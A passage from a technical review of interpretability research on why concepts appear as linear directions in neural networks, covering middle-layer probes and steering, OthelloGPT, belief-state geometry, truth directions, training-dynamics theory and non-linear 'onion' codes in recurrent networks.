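Merullo and colleagues state that they cannot draw causal conclusions, because that would require pretraining a model again on altered data, which is expensive. Comparing subjects within a single relation at least rules out differences between relations as an explanation. Rohweder and colleagues made this comparison for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model could name both cities for every country. The linear map found the capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers added, which appear less often in text. This gap is consistent with the frequency account, but if the map's 12 successes had fallen at random among the 22 countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 8 percent of the time.

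Changing the corpus in a controlled way would be a more decisive test. Two models would start from the same weights and train on the same text, except that one corpus would mention each company together with its CEO a hundred times as often. If co-occurrence makes a relation linear, the map should begin to work for company–CEO only in the model trained on the altered corpus. If the number of possible answers is the obstacle, that model will name more CEOs correctly, but the map will still fail.

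The corresponding change for gender is to delete text from the training data. If transformers behave like word embeddings, deleting every passage that mentions "king" near "queen" should leave the gender direction almost intact, but removing the differences in how often "he" and "she" appear near each of those words should weaken it.

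## 2023–2026: why the clearest directions lie in middle layers

Experiments usually find the clearest concept directions in middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. The softmax theorems don't explain it because they cover only f(x), the vector passed to the final softmax. Experiments on the corpus can show which regularities in text produce a direction, but not how deep in the network it should appear.

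### Where probes and steering work best

In OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict Othello moves, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent accuracy at the fourth layer. Probing and steering for the sentiment of movie reviews work best in the middle of a network and then decline. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books improve until about halfway through the network and then level off. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained probes to separate true from false factual statements in the 32-layer LLaMA-3 8B. The probe at layer 11 was the most accurate, but accuracy exceeded 95 percent in all the middle and last layers.

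These results differ in how much they conflict with the theory. Sentiment becomes harder to read towards the output, which the softmax theorems do not predict. Place and time are as readable at the end as halfway through, and truth is almost as readable. Lee and colleagues also compare studies of different models and different concepts. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, for example, tested word pairs only at the last layer, so their results cannot show whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

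The best layer for steering also depends on how many layers come after it. A vector added at layer 15 of 28 passes through 13 more layers, which can spread its effect to many later positions. The same vector added just before the output only shifts the scores for the next token.

### Othello: what a probe finds and what the model uses

OthelloGPT learned from lists of moves in 20 million games, with no information about the board or the rules. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Black and White follow the same rule, so the legal moves depend only on which squares are empty, which hold the current player's discs and which hold the opponent's.

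This explains why probes for "black" and "white" did much worse, at 62 to 75 percent. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m·t = 1. If the activation stores m and t along two separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The two with a black disc are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A concept can therefore look non-linear just because researchers chose unsuitable labels.

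High probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the direction. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a probe may recover properties of the token that no later layer depends on. Researchers have to change the activation along the direction and observe the output to find out whether the model uses it.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, ran this test on 1,000 held-out positions. In each position, they chose a disc to flip or remove so that the board stayed legal but the set of legal moves changed. They then added the probe's direction for the square's new state to the activations in every layer. The model's predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They searched over ten strengths for each change in each position, so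 the result doesn't show that one strength works everywhere. It is still good evidence that the model uses these directions.

In the same paper, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether the probes' 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares, share a structure. They trained a probe that builds every direction from a vector for the square and a vector for the state. It was almost perfectly accurate with 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states, and the square vectors formed a surface that reflected the rows and columns of the board. With 64 dimensions for the squares, its directions matched those of separately trained linear probes almost exactly. That match is weak evidence of shared structure, because a probe of this size can reproduce any set of linear probes. The main evidence is the modest reduction to 52 dimensions and the arrangement of the square vectors.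 This evidence suggests that a list of separate directions may leave out how the model combines squares with their states.

### What context adds on the way to the middle

Concept directions become clearer from the first layer to the middle partly because the model uses context. No fixed vector can be right for both the month "May" and the verb. A word-embedding model's single vector for "May" mixes the two, which puts it off the circle that the other months form.

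Karkada and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. When the prompt was only the name of a month, the vector for "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers, and the months came closer to forming a circle. The layers therefore corrected the vector only when attention could draw on the preceding words.

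Co-occurrence statistics may still determine the circle that "May" moves towards, but they do not explain how the network moves it there, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory for this step. Their plots also cover only one ambiguous word, so they do not show how much of the general improvement in early layers has the same cause.

### What the last layer can leave out

A transformer's architecture plausibly explains why concept directions become less clear after the middle layers. Attention in each layer reads vectors from the layer below, so later positions never use the last layer's output. Information that helps predict later tokens but not the next one is therefore useful only in earlier layers. For example, after "The film was awful. I saw it on", the next word is probably a day of the week. The reviewer's opinion hardly affects that prediction, but it matters a few words later.

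*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with artificial sequences whose hidden states were known. One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). If an observer who joins at an unknown point sees "01", the random digit must come next, followed by a 0. After "10", either observed digit could have been the random one. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after it is 0 with a probability of only 1/4.

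The best next-token prediction is the same after either observation, but the beliefs about the hidden state differ. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to recover the belief states from the residual stream.

In the first process, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions. The belief states form a fractal, and projecting the 64-dimensional last-layer vectors onto a plane found by regression closely reproduced it. The projected fractal emerged gradually during training, also appeared for held-out inputs, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

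The second process emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Their full geometry was present in the activations of all layers together, but not in the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered vectors correlated much more strongly with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

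This supports the idea that a transformer keeps information for later tokens and can discard it before the output. It doesn't establish a peak in the middle layers, because Shai and colleagues had to combine the layers to recover the beliefs of the second process. It also doesn't explain why the representation is linear. The regressions were linear in the probabilities themselves, while in the theory of Liu and colleagues, f(x) is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. These two kinds of linearity are hard to distinguish when no probability is close to zero or one.

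### Later layers start with linear maps

Middle layers may encode concepts linearly partly because every later layer starts by multiplying the residual stream by weight matrices. A neuron in a later layer computes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold, so a single neuron can detect a concept that is represented as a direction.

Suppose an Othello model's activation has one direction with the value 1 when square D3 is mine, another for D4 being yours and a third for D5 being empty. A single neuron that adds the three values and switches on above 2.5 then detects a legal move at D5. If the activation stored "black" and "white" instead, the layer would need one neuron for Black's turns and another for White's. Lee and colleagues mention the more general idea that networks favour representations from which they can retrieve information with little computation,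 but call it largely speculative.

The argument explains only why models would tend to represent concepts as directions, because a layer with several neurons can also use a concept that has no direction, though it needs more neurons to do so. It also doesn't explain why differences between vectors would be parallel, since a neuron only needs to be able to read the concept linearly. The output matrix is also a linear map, but it is used only to predict the next token, while many neurons and attention heads use a middle layer's vector for different tasks.

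### A truth direction that helps with later tokens

Ravfogel and colleagues work through an example of a direction that helps a model predict later tokens. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that recognizes the first statement as false can then assign less probability to the correct answer in the second.

In their artificial language, each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many attributes, knowing which case applies lowers the loss on the last token by

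−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 if half the texts are true but only 0.056 if 99 percent are. The token after the first attribute is the second subject, which is random and doesn't depend on whether the first pair is true. Predicting it therefore gives the model no reason to record whether the first attribute was correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the mechanism with a one-layer transformer whose embeddings are all perpendicular. In a simplified version with all strengths equal to 1, attention to "France" contributes out(Paris) − in(France), where in(x) is the input vector of word x and out(x) is its output vector. Attention to "Paris" contributes in(France) − out(Paris), so the two contributions cancel after "France Paris". After "France Rome", they add up to out(Paris) − in(France) + in(Italy) − out(Rome), which has a squared length of 4.

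True pairs thus lie at the centre and false pairs in many directions around it, so no plane separates them. The rescaling step that follows, called layer normalization, makes them separable. If every vector also has a fixed component of length 1, the total length is 1 for a true pair and √5 for a false one. After division by the total length, the fixed component is 1 for true pairs and 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold on that component separates them. Normalization has turned a difference in length into a difference along one direction. It also enlarges the scores after true pairs, which raises the probability the model assigns to the attribute it has memorized.

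The simplified model provably has no linear truth direction without normalization and does have one with it. A one-layer model with trainable embeddings and ρ = 0.99 first memorized the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches, and predicted them even after false pairs. A linear truth direction then appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false pairs. With more layers, in some training runs the model recorded truth at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject, consistent with the idea that models store information for later tokens.

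Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same phases when trained on natural-language facts about one relation at a time. In LLaMA-3 8B, putting two false sentences rather than two true ones before a statement made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. Adding the average difference between true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. The effect of false context fits the theory, but a general tendency to continue patterns would also explain it.

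The assumption that false statements cluster in text is the weakest part of the explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues counted events labelled "certain-false" in 2,913 news articles. These were 2.1 percent of all events, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance predicts. However, such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a true report that an attack did not take place counts as a false event. The figures therefore do not measure whether false statements cluster. The experiments also tested one relation at a time, so they do not explain why a single truth direction often works across unrelated subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

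### Exact training dynamics in a hidden layer

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how parallel two difference vectors become in a hidden layer. Applied to gender and royalty, the derivation splits the gender differences into a part a that royals and commoners share and a perpendicular part b with opposite signs for the two groups:

king − queen = a + b, man − woman = a − b

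The cosine between the differences is then (|a|² − |b|²)/(|a|² + |b|²), or (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) with ν = |b|²/|a|². The differences are parallel if ν = 0 and perpendicular if ν = 1.

The cosine determines how well a probe trained on royals works on commoners. Yang and colleagues approximate the probe's error rate as Φ(−r·cosine), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is half the distance between the commoner classes, divided by their spread along the probe. With r = 2, the error is 2 percent for parallel differences, 9 percent for a cosine of 0.67 and 50 percent for perpendicular differences.

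For a network with one hidden layer, no non-linearities and a squared-error loss, they solved the whole course of training. It ends with

ν(hidden) = √(ν(inputs) · ν(targets))

Suppose the four inputs are equally far apart, so ν(inputs) = 1, and ν(targets) = 0.04, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.92 between the target differences. The hidden layer then ends with ν = 0.2 and a cosine of 0.67. If each of the four words instead has its own unrelated target, ν(targets) is also 1 and the hidden differences are perpendicular, as in neural collapse. If the differences are exactly parallel in either the inputs or the targets, they are also exactly parallel in the hidden layer.

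The cosine can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. Each part at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, the shared part initially grows 25 times as fast as the other and soon dominates. Its growth later slows, and the other part partly catches up. Suppose both parts start with a squared length of 0.0001 in the theory's units, which makes the initial cosine 0, and time is scaled so that the shared part's initial growth rate is 1. The cosine is then above 0.999 at t = 12, falls to 0.94 at t = 252 and 0.70 at about t = 5,200, and approaches 0.67. Smaller starting values allow a higher peak.

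Unlike the softmax theorems, this result covers a layer before the output, but it does not predict that directions are clearest in hidden layers. After long training, ν in the hidden layer lies between its values in the inputs and targets, so the differences there cannot be more parallel than in both the inputs and the targets. During training they can be more parallel than in both, which may matter for language models because they see most of their text only once.

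The exact solution also assumes two balanced binary concepts and an output matrix that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to deeper and non-linear networks. They report that depth improves alignment and that the differences are less parallel after a non-linearity than before it, with evidence from Gemma 4, an open language model, and DINOv3, a vision model. Neither the exact solution nor its extension includes attention, which the "May" result depends on.

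### Recognizing new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue from what a network can do rather than how it trains. They asked what vectors must look like if linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. They required the classifiers to be correct on unseen combinations, and classifiers trained on different permitted samples to agree on the probabilities for each input. For binary concepts and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, they proved that each vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and that the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular.

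Parallel differences between word pairs do not guarantee that a linear classifier will label a new word correctly. For example, if "man" is at (0, 0), "king" at (2, 0), "woman" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (3, 1), the analogy is exact. But a max-margin gender classifier trained on "man", "king" and "queen" puts its boundary halfway between "king" and "queen", where the two coordinates add up to 3. The coordinates of "woman" add up to only 2, so the classifier labels the word male. If "woman" were at (0, 1) and "queen" at (2, 1), the gender and royalty directions would be perpendicular, and a classifier trained on any three of the words would label the fourth correctly.

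Uselis and colleagues found that vectors in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO can be partly split into such sums, and that the parts are nearly perpendicular. Models with more of this structure were more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation is more informative than the near-perpendicularity, which is again weak evidence in high dimensions.

The theorem assumes linear readability and derives the other properties from it, so it cannot explain why concepts are linearly readable. It applies to any layer that feeds linear classifiers, including a middle layer, but it does not explain why training would produce a network that meets its requirements. One of these, that the probabilities be identical after every retraining, is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization.

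### Sequences stored by magnitude

Recurrent networks also start each step by multiplying their hidden state by weight matrices, but some store information without giving it separate directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. At the end of the input, one hidden vector has to hold the entire sequence.

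The researchers then changed one or more tokens in that vector and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They tested three hypotheses about how the network stores the tokens. The table gives the success rate for each size of hidden vector.

| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
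| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A separate magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95 percent of sequences correctly, but only the third hypothesis fits them. They use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs and mark its position by the size of the vector. The sequence "b, d, a" might become b + 0.1d + 0.01a. The network outputs the token with the largest component, receives that token back as its next input, subtracts its component from the hidden vector and continues with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It needs fewer dimensions than giving each pair of token and position its own perpendicular direction, because 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 pairs and 64 dimensions hold at most 64 perpendicular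 directions.

The small GRUs are a counterexample to linear readability, but they support the other two senses of "linear", parallel differences and steering. Linear probes failed on the 64-dimensional networks, and so did small non-linear probes that had to read the whole sequence at once. A one-dimensional example shows how steering can work where a linear probe fails. If each of two tokens is +1 or −1, and the hidden state is the first token plus 0.1 times the second, the four possible sequences give 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The second token is +1 at 1.1 and −0.9, and −1 at 0.9 and −1.1, so no threshold can separate its two values. But changing it from −1 to +1 always adds 0.2, so the differences are parallel, and adding 0.2 to the hidden state steers the token. The intervention in the table's last row works the same way, by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the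 position.

The network can use this code because it receives its previous output as input. Networks of the same size without this feedback stored the tokens in separate subspaces. The form of the code therefore depended on how many dimensions were available and on how the network would retrieve the tokens, which is consistent with the argument about easy retrieval.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the network with free vectors in their analysis and concluded that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. The GRUs do not contradict their theorems, which concern next-token prediction. In an onion representation, the next token is the dominant component, and the output layer can read it directly. The tokens that a linear probe cannot recover are the ones used only for later outputs. The conclusion may therefore hold at the output layer, but it does not extend to everything in a hidden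 state.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. A transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention can read earlier positions. But Csordás and colleagues suggest that similar pressure could arise in large language models, which may have to represent far more concepts than their residual streams have dimensions.
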